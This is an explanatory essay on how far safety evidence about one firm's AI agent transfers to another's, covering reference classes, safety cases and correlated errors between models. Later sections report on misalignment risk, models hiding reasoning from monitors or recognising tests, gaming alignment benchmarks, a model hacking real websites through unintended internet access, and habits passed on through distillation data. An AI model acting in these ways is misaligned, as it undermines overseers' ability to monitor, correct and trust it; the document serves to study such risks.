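# When safety evidence about one developer's AI system should count for another's

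## The question and the background it needs

Safety evidence about an AI system is information that bears on how likely the system is to cause harm. Almost all of it concerns one particular system, and comes from testing that system, watching it in use or recording how its developer made it. People who have to judge a new system seldom have much evidence about it, but they often have plenty about similar older systems, including some from other companies. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and medical devices have long faced the question of how much weight to give evidence about one company's product when judging another's, but the question is fairly new for AI.

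### Firm A and Firm B

In an invented example, Firm A sells an AI agent, meaning an AI system that can use tools and take actions with little human oversight. Online shops use it to look up customers' orders, pay refunds and pass difficult complaints to a human. It has done this for a year without a serious incident, such as showing one customer's data to another or paying a large sum to a fraudster. Firm B now offers a new agent for the same work. B's agent is about as capable as A's, but Firm B has only two weeks of test results for it. B's sales staff point out that agents like theirs have served shoppers safely for a year. How much should A's record count as evidence that B's agent is safe?

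Two weeks of tests can't settle the matter alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, so reliability over many conversations is much harder to achieve than reliability in one. Rare failures are even harder to catch. Suppose a serious failure occurs in one conversation in 50,000. An agent with that flaw would have about a 90% chance of getting through 5,000 test conversations without a serious failure, and would then produce about twenty in its first million real conversations. B's clean test results are almost as likely to come from a fairly dangerous agent as from a safe one, which is why it is tempting to fill the gap with evidence from A's year.

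Regulators, evaluators, insurers and forecasters all have to decide whether A's safety evidence should count for B's agent, but for different purposes. A regulator must decide whether B's agent may go on sale or stay on sale. In the European Union, the Commission's powers to request information about general-purpose AI models, get access to them and recall them were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An outside evaluator with a fixed budget must choose which of A's tests to repeat on B's agent. An insurer must set a price before B's customers have had any losses. One insurer, Cowbell, has already announced a separate liability policy for American companies that deploy AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A forecaster wants only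 a probability, such as the chance that B's agent causes a serious incident in its first year.

The buyer, here the shop, is probably worst placed. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. A shop that relies on public documents will often have no safety results for comparing A's agent with B's.

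All these people can go wrong in two opposite ways. They can disregard A's year-long record and insist on testing everything from scratch. That wastes money and knowledge, and it keeps a possibly safer product off the market while B builds its own record. It may also be impossible, because developers replace their models so often that a system may be obsolete within a year. Or they can trust a record that does not apply. The shop might then install B's agent because of A's record, skip the checks it would have made on an unknown product, and learn from its customers that the two agents behave differently.

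The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: a government that acts on weak evidence may write useless rules, but one that waits may allow serious harm. Borrowed records present a similar trade-off, because a regulator who becomes stricter about them will reject more good products, and one who becomes more lenient will let through more bad ones. Only better knowledge of how the two systems compare can reduce both errors. Some errors also do more harm than others. A shop can tolerate a few wrong delivery dates, so it might reasonably accept A's record as a guide to how often B's agent will give them. It would need stronger evidence about leaks of payment details, which are more harmful.

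### What goes into an agent

"B's agent" usually has several parts, and more than one company may have made them. Its central part is an AI model, a program that takes in inputs and produces predictions, classifications or new content such as text. Developers train modern models by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs on a large amount of data improve. A base model is a trained model that developers train further to make one or more products. They may use more specialised data, or reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. These developers may work for a different company from the one that made the base model.

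The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's guide notes that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, adds in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses are designed differently.

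How far safety evidence about one system applies to another depends heavily on which part of the system produces the safe behavior. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a customer support agent in which the agent must verify the customer's identity and pay a refund of no more than 100 dollars. Suppose Firm A's agent has never paid out more than that. Further training may have made the model careful with money. Alternatively, the model may attempt a larger payment every week, and a line of code that A's engineers wrote in the harness blocks it. In the second case, A's refund record is evidence about that line of code, which Firm B doesn't have even if it bought the same model.

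The word "developer" is hard to define for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, so Firm B is a developer even if it has never trained a model. Staufer and colleagues describe how the business software firm HubSpot lets customers assemble their own agents, which run only on models from OpenAI. HubSpot and the customer both shape the finished agent, and neither has a full view of the other's contribution. If such an agent runs for a year without incident, OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer might each claim the credit.

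### Capability and propensity

Firm B's agent is "about as able" as Firm A's. This describes its capability, or what it can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a stricter definition from philosophers, that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. An agent that can find a customer's home address may or may not tend to give it to a stranger who asks politely.

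Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For capability they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. A propensity behaves differently, since a system can have too little of it or too much. So they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

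$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

In this formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30, and a 1% chance of 500. On average these pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the middle option is best. A reckless system picks the 1% chance of 500, and an overcautious one takes the certain 10. Similarly, an agent handling refunds may be too generous and give money away, or too stingy and refuse people with good claims.

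The two formulas have different consequences for Firm B. If B's agent is at least as capable as A's, it should do at least as well wherever capability limits success. The same inference doesn't work for propensities, because a stronger propensity may be better or worse, and a capability score doesn't reveal how strong it is. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six families of language models, whose propensities they pushed in either direction. Systems with similar capabilities then performed differently in predictable ways, and capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. The induced propensities were mild, such as preferring red to blue or answering questions beyond the system's knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that equally capable systems can behave differently, but not how much the agents of two real firms differ.

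Regulators also draw this distinction. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine their models' propensities as well as their capabilities.

### Three kinds of evidence

Firm A could support a claim that its agent is safe with test results, the agent's operating record, or an account of how the agent was developed. Each kind of evidence has a different weakness and applies to Firm B's agent in a different way.

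Test results come from trials under controlled conditions. The tests are quick and other evaluators can repeat them, so B can run A's tests on its own agent rather than rely on A's scores. But results on standard tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Many tests also examine only the model. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of 30 agents had a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, written for the agent itself.

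An operating record is the history of a system in real use. It covers odd requests and dishonest customers that test writers fail to imagine, but it includes only the failures that somebody noticed. A's "year without a serious incident" is weak evidence if nobody at Firm A was looking for incidents. The record may also cover more than one system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and can change without notice. They want operating data to be recent, authentic and traceable to a version of the system. If A's supplier swapped the model in month nine, then A too is borrowing evidence from a different system when it cites the first eight months.

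The account of the development process covers what data the developer used, how it trained the model, who checked the work and what monitoring followed. The argument from process to safety is indirect. Lee and colleagues state it most strongly, arguing that the developer followed a safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The argument depends on that second premise. Still, this may be the easiest evidence for a rival to obtain legitimately, because Firm B can copy A's procedures if A publishes them, even though it cannot repeat A's history.

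Developers increasingly assemble such material into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. B's sales pitch takes one of the argument forms that Lee and colleagues list, "System X is similar to System Y, which is safe". They accept this form as a starting point when there is little evidence about a new system, but warn that the analogy weakens as the two systems diverge in architecture or context. They also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments, and found that claims to be no worse than some baseline often omit how well the baseline's own safety was established. B's pitch has the same omission, since nobody has yet said who checked Firm A.

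### Similar to what?

Anyone who uses other systems' records to judge B's agent has to pick a reference class, the group of cases whose record is used to estimate a probability for a new case. Philosophers have long known that any single case belongs to many classes, and that these can give conflicting probabilities. For AI systems, people usually use one of three classes.

Lee and colleagues imagine a developer that updates a language model and infers that the update is safe because its two predecessors ran safely for over a year. The inference assumes that the same developer produced all three with the same staff, methods and standards. On this view, developer A's safety record counts as evidence for A's next agent but not for B's, and B should cite its own earlier products, if it has any.

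*The same architecture or base model.* An architecture is a design, and two firms can train networks of the same design on different data and get very different models. Products that share a base model also start from the same trained weights. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding company Cursor took Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, trained it further on a large dataset of mostly computer code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Outsiders could not at first ask whether Kimi's safety record should count for Composer 2, because Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive added that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from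 the base, so the two models may behave quite differently.

One possible reference class is the whole industry. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, the kind of data an insurer would want for setting premiums. But businesses that only deploy AI, like the shops in the example, barely appear in it, so this large class contains almost no cases like theirs.

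Firms A and B could easily be unconnected as developers but build on the same model family. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evidence from the different classes can also conflict. Firm B's last product might have leaked customer data, while the model under its new agent has behaved well for a dozen other companies. A judge who looks at only one of these classes will be either alarmed or reassured, depending on which.

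### Evidence for and evidence against

So far A's record has been good, and B would like it to count for its own product. Now suppose that in its thirteenth month A's agent sends a list of customers' addresses to a stranger. B's sales staff will then stress the differences between the two products. Such a failure is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour in September 2026, according to the Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

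The similarities that matter between the two agents may differ from one piece of news to the next. A's good year came from everything that kept its agent safe, including the model, the harness and the staff who took over difficult complaints, and B needs a match for all of that before it can expect the same result. A's leak may have come from one faulty part, and if B's agent contains that part, B has reason to worry however different the rest is. It still seems roughly right that a forecaster who wants an accurate probability should weigh good and bad news about the same property by the same standard. A regulator has a further reason to treat the two separately, because wrongly approving B's agent and wrongly issuing a warning about it harm different people, and the regulator may want stronger evidence for one decision than for the other.

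## Stating the safety claim and choosing the class to compare with

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among classes that give conflicting probabilities the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a standard example in which 99% of the people at a rodeo got in without paying. Among the former boy scouts there, 10% didn't pay, and among the Canadians 33% didn't. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout at the rodeo, and nobody has a separate record for that group. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on which group one puts him in.

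*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) describes a court that faced the same problem when sentencing Charles Shonubi, who arrived at a New York airport in 1991 carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight. That judgment did not stand, for lack of "specific evidence", and the next estimate used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers from the same airport and period. Restricting the comparison by nationality and airport was open to question, because Shonubi also belonged to other groups that would have given different estimates. For example, he worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably smuggles no heroin.

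### What philosophers have proposed

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A class gets narrower as one adds conditions, such as "agents that handle refunds, for online shops, on this base model". But the narrowest class of all contains only the case itself, and the court made the mistake of using that class when it multiplied by eight. One also can't always tell which of two classes is narrower. For example, "agents on B's base model" and "agents that pay refunds for shops" overlap, but neither contains the other. Reichenbach also did not define "reliable", and Buchholz agrees with the philosopher Alan Hájek that its meaning may depend on the purpose.

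Wesley Salmon added that a class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further way of dividing it would change the probability. In his terms a feature is relevant if

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{class, feature}) \neq P(\text{failure} \mid \text{class})$$

One should divide the class by every relevant feature and by no irrelevant ones, then use the broadest class that remains. This rightly stops Firm B from excluding agents over an irrelevant feature, such as not having a blue logo. But the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite amount of data can show that a class meets it, as Roth and Tolbert point out.

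According to Buchholz, Hájek argued in 2007 that every common interpretation of probability faces the problem of choosing a comparison class, not just the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. A forecaster who uses a probability to express only her own confidence must still decide which facts about B's agent to base it on. None of these proposals picks out the right class for every purpose.

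### Two systems or forty

Suppose a regulator wants to know the chance that B's agent has a serious incident in its first year. Two earlier agents did the same work on the same base model, and neither had a serious incident. Forty earlier agents did customer service of some kind on various models, and six of them had one. The incident rate is 0% in the narrow class and 15% in the broad class.

The narrow class's 0% is nearly worthless as an estimate. Even if half of all such agents had serious incidents, two in a row would have none a quarter of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval is 0% to 84% for the narrow class and about 6% to 30% for the broad class. Millions of incident-free conversations with the two older agents would not improve the narrow class's estimate much. They would show how those two agents behave, but B's agent is a third, and the regulator would still have seen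 only two examples of how such agents turn out.

The broad class may be misleading because it mixes unlike systems, but it can be quite badly off and still give the better estimate. Let the true rate for agents like B's be 10%. An estimate from two such agents has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2}} \approx 0.21$$

or 21 percentage points. Now let the true rate in the broad class be 30%, three times too high. An estimate from forty of those agents has a typical error of

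$$\sqrt{(0.3 - 0.1)^2 + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40}} \approx 0.21$$

which is about the same. With only two systems in the narrow class, the broad class has to be wrong by a factor of three before it does worse.

Salmon's advice suggests looking for a class in between. Perhaps 20 of the 40 agents could pay refunds, the other 20 could only answer questions, and five of the six incidents happened in the refund group. B's agent pays refunds, so the refund group's rate of 25% is probably a better estimate than the overall 15%, because an agent that controls money has more ways to cause serious trouble. The figures alone are weak support, though. If the power to pay refunds made no difference, six incidents would still split at least as unevenly as five to one about 18% of the time.

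### Predictions about many systems

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem gets easier for someone who makes many predictions. They build on multicalibration, a method from research on fairness in algorithms, which requires predictions to match the record in many overlapping classes at once. Let $f(e)$ be the predicted probability of an incident for agent $e$, and let $F(e)$ be 1 if the agent has an incident and 0 if it doesn't. The predictions are consistent with a class $S$, within a margin $\epsilon$, if

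$$\big|\,E[f(e) \mid e \in S] - E[F(e) \mid e \in S]\,\big| \leq \epsilon$$

The average prediction for the class must be close to the share of the class that had incidents. A regulator who licensed hundreds of agents could require this for each base model, each developer and each line of work, without choosing one of them as the correct class.

Two forecasters might pass all these checks and still disagree about many agents. Roth and Tolbert's solution is for the regulator to make another class from the agents to which one forecaster gave a much higher probability of an incident than the other did. The fraction of these agents that had incidents can't match both forecasters' average probabilities, so at least one forecaster has to revise. Given enough data, repeating this removes the large disagreements.

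The method doesn't settle a dispute about one agent, as Roth and Tolbert accept. If two forecasters disagree only about B's agent, the class of disagreements has one member. The regulator in the example also has only six incidents to divide among the base models, developers and lines of work. For now, the method is more useful as an ideal than as a way to judge Firm B.

### Matching the class to the claim

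The class is easier to choose once Firm B says exactly what it is claiming. "Our agent is safe" is too vague for any record to confirm or refute. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies generally don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Lee and colleagues want developers to make conditional claims, which state the context, controls and capabilities that the developer assumes. B might claim that this version of its agent, with access to order records and a refund limit of 100 dollars, will show one customer's data to another in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations.

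That might be true because the agent can't access other customers' data, because it can but doesn't, or because B's safeguards catch it when it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains claims of all three kinds. Much of it concerns the risk that the company's models will cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

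Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning or acting in ways that a monitor can't follow. The developer's identity matters relatively little for claims that a system *cannot* do something. If A's agent tries hard to break into a shop's payment database and fails, a less capable agent with the same tools will probably fail too, whoever made it. This inference doesn't work for a more capable agent, and it may not work for an agent that has a lower overall score but is better at breaking into databases.

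Anthropic defined its class this way in February 2026, when it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". That wording comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion, so the argument was uncertain evidence of safety even for the less capable Anthropic models.

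For claims that a system *will not* do something, training matters more, because equally capable agents can behave differently. The better class is usually systems with similar training, which often means the same developer's earlier models. How much better depends on how far developers' models differ in behaviour. Anthropic used this class in August when it cited experience with its earlier models as evidence against severe hidden misalignment in the new ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of that argument but fears that Anthropic reads too much into part of it. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

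Test scores are also a worse guide to propensities than to capabilities. A model can't easily fake the ability to solve a hard problem, but it can learn what graders of good behaviour want to see. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. This makes a record of real use more valuable. In a review of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents. It was concerned, among other things, that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make the alignment tests weaker evidence.

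Claims that *safeguards* will stop a failure depend mostly on how a firm operates, because people have to set the permissions correctly, keep the filters running and read the alerts. Anthropic claims that its monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Mowshowitz is sceptical, partly because of an evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The most useful class for judging Firm B's safeguards is therefore B's other products, even if they run on different models, since a year without failures at Firm A is hardly any evidence that people at B read the alerts.

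One can combine these classes by breaking the failure into steps:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{safeguards miss it} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose A's model tries to send out another customer's data in one of 2,000 conversations, and A's harness misses one attempt in 100. A's agent then leaks data in one of 200,000 conversations. If B uses the same model with little further training, it might reasonably use A's figure of one in 2,000 for attempts. But if B's harness misses one attempt in ten, B's agent would leak data in one of 20,000 conversations, ten times as often as A's.

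However, both steps depend on the model's capability. A model that is better at hiding what it does may also get more attempts past the same harness. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. So B can't keep using an old miss rate after it switches to a much stronger model.

### Why claims about inability expire

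In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so it falls well short of a full independent check. Still, their reason affects which future models the record can be used as evidence for. If they had trusted the training, Anthropic could have offered the record as evidence about its next model from a similar process. A record that depends on limited capability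 applies only to models that are no more capable, and leading companies are trying to build more capable ones.

The margin can disappear quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. They found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. If a dangerous job is four times as long as the longest that today's best model can manage, two doublings would use up that margin in a little over seven months. This is a rough estimate, since being good at long software tasks is not the same as being good at theft or deception, but it suggests that a claim about inability should come with a capability ceiling and a date for checking it again.

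A model may also approach a limit before anyone is sure it has. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The argument by analogy

B's pitch, that its agent is safe because it resembles A's, needs more premises than it states. They are roughly these:

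- A's agent really is safe where it now works.
- B's agent shares certain features with it.
- Those features are the reason why A's agent is safe.
- B's agent has no additional feature that would cause harm, and its setting is no more dangerous.

Lee and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its language model and cites two predecessors' years of safe operation. That developer has a decent chance of supporting all of this, because it holds the old logs, knows what it changed, and can run the same tests on all three models. Even so, it might be wrong about why the old models were safe.

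Firm B is in a much weaker position because it can't see whether A's staff ever looked for incidents, and it can't inspect A's training data or harness to find out what the two agents share. Independent reviewers may not provide this information either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The premise about why A's agent is safe is probably the hardest for B to defend, because even Firm A may not know whether that safety comes from the model, the refund limit or the human staff.

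The premise about the setting can hold up quite well when the developer changes. Both agents serve online shops and deal with similar fraudsters and impatient customers, so in this respect A's agent is a better comparison than B's own last product if that product summarised legal documents. The analogy also works better for some claims than for others. If B claims only that its agent cannot break into the payment database, it mainly needs to show that the agent is no more capable than A's and has no better tools. To claim that the agent will not give an address to a persistent caller, B needs to know something about how A trained its model, and A has little reason to share that.

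### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

Because many classes are defensible, B's sales staff can look up all the records and cite the most flattering one. A's sales staff can reply that B's agent belongs with first products from inexperienced firms, many of which went badly. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis". Some of them value reference classes because they make people rely on a track record instead of their own story about why this case is special. Critics answer that people can use the same story to choose the class.

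Even honest-looking choices can mislead if the person making them has enough to choose from. Suppose that there are eight plausible classes, none of which is really informative about B's agent, and that each has a 20% chance of showing a spotless record by luck. If the classes are independent, the chance that B finds at least one spotless record is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$$

Overlapping classes would make the chance somewhat lower, but B would still have a good chance of finding something to put in its brochure.

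The usual remedy is to state the claim, the class and the definition of an incident before seeing the result. Medical researchers similarly register the main outcome of a trial before they run it. Anthropic took a step in this direction in 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. A later model outside that scope would need a new argument, however well the older models had behaved.

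Naming the class in advance does little good when the records are already public, because Firm B's staff know about A's good year when they choose A as the comparison. A regulator could get around this by publishing one rule for choosing classes and applying it to every applicant, or by asking each applicant for the failure rates in several classes. B should also have to keep its chosen class when the news is bad. If it cited every agent on its base model to win approval, it shouldn't be able to drop one that later leaks a list of addresses. If there is a good reason to change the class, for example because investigators trace the leak to a harness that B doesn't use, B should have to give the reason and publish the old class's failure rate next to the new one's.

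## Checking what two AI systems have in common

The safety record of Firm A's agent is relevant to Firm B's agent only if the two agents share whatever caused that record. Other resemblances are not enough, because Firm B can always find some.

### A checklist of shared causes

The table starts with the causes that usually tie two systems' failures together most directly.

| Shared cause | Why both systems may fail | What an outsider can check | What only the developer or its supplier knows |
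|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Both products run the same model | Weight files, if public; nearly identical mistakes | Which version each product runs, and when it changed |
| Same base model | Both models start with the same habits and gaps | Licences, names left in the software, similar mistakes | How far further training changed the model |
| Training on the other model's outputs | One model can pick up the other's habits | Similar wording, which is a weak clue | Which outputs the developer used and how it filtered them |
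| Shared data | Both models learn the same errors from the same text | Datasets that the developer names | The full mixture of data |
| Shared training method | The same rewards can encourage the same shortcuts | Published descriptions | The actual rewards and graders |
| Shared safeguards | One trick may get past both filters | Tests from outside; a supplier's list of customers | Settings, and whether anyone reads the alerts |
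| Shared harness | Both agents have the same tools, instructions and limits | Open-source code | Private instructions and permissions |

The order is only a rough guide. If a line of code in the harness is what stops oversized refunds, whether the two systems share that code matters far more than whether they share weights.

The last column is the longest in practice, because most leading companies keep their weights, data and instructions secret. Cursor, for example, didn't name the base model of Composer 2 at launch. If Firm B rents its model from a supplier, it may not know everything in this column about its own agent, and it will know even less about A's. The EU's code of practice therefore requires a developer to have visibility into the other model before relying on similarity to it.

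### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

Outsiders can at least compare what two models get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models they calculated

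$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{questions on which both gave the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both got wrong}}$$

They left out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right.

Average agreement was 0.42 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 0.13 if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm it was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for random picks. Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to agreement when the other features are held fixed.

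| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy (starting level) | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

Most of the agreement beyond chance is common to the whole industry. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two unrelated models of average accuracy agree 0.27 more than chance. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds 0.14, so about two-thirds of the excess agreement between related models would exist even if they shared neither. Agreement also grows with accuracy. On Helm, high accuracy in both models raises agreement about six times as much as a shared company does. Forty agents from ten companies therefore count as fewer than forty independent examples, and the earlier estimate of their incident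 rate is less certain than it looked.

A few pairs agreed far more than their known ties would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Agreement that close suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models share weights. A regulator who saw it would have good reason to ask both firms whether they do.

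Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers attract nearly every model. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley thought such questions were exceptional. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, also found that some shared error patterns come from a preference for certain answer letters, though one small model accounted for most of that effect.

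The more serious limit for Firm B is that these are errors of knowledge, such as naming the wrong chemical element, which are not unsafe actions. An agent can pay a fraudster without getting any fact wrong. The measure also doesn't reflect how often each model fails. A model that gets 10% of questions wrong and one that gets 50% wrong could give the same wrong answer to every question they both miss. High agreement would give B's regulator a reason to look for A's known weaknesses in B's agent, but hardly any reason to think that B's agent fails as rarely as A's.

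### What later studies of shared errors add

Shared errors also appear outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reported an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Asking three companies' models for a forecast was only slightly more informative than asking one.

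Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to predict shared errors from ordinary chat. They asked 38 models from 20 providers the same open-ended questions and measured how well pairs of responses compress together. If all sizes are measured after compression, the distance between two responses is

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{size of both joined together} - \text{size of the smaller one}}{\text{size of the larger one}}$$

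Two responses that share a lot of structure take up little more space together than one does alone, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that length and the mix of characters would explain.

Pairs of systems whose responses were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, and the tests did not include agents with tools. An outsider could use the method to decide which pairs to investigate first, but it is too weak to settle whether A's record applies to B.

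Firm B might hope to avoid shared errors by having another company's model check its agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If the agent accepts a share $a$ of false claims, the checker accepts a share $b$, and their errors have correlation $r$, then the share that gets past both is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

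Suppose B's agent believes 10% of fraudulent refund requests and the checker believes 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of the requests would fool both. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. If the errors had that correlation, 2.9% of the requests would fool both. Their average across families was 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the checker's error rate would reduce it to 1.9%.

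In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. B would probably do better to buy a more accurate checker than one from an unfamiliar company.

There is less evidence on whether models share weaknesses in safety itself. One likely shared weakness is handling languages other than English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 configurations from five families of closed models and reports a general weakening of safety outside English. If A's customers all wrote in English, A's good year would be poor evidence for a shop whose customers don't, whichever company made the agent.

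### Habits that pass through training data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on the outputs of an older one, the teacher. Researchers call this distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that it can transmit habits through data that seem to have nothing to do with them, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

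1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away any output that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
3. They train the student on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on the teacher's numbers, the student often names cats far more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. Their explanation is that two copies of one network store things in the same places, so adjusting the student's weights to match the teacher's numbers also moves them towards the teacher's other habits.

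Later experiments support a weaker version of the same-base rule. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small research models in many combinations and counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of less than one point. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

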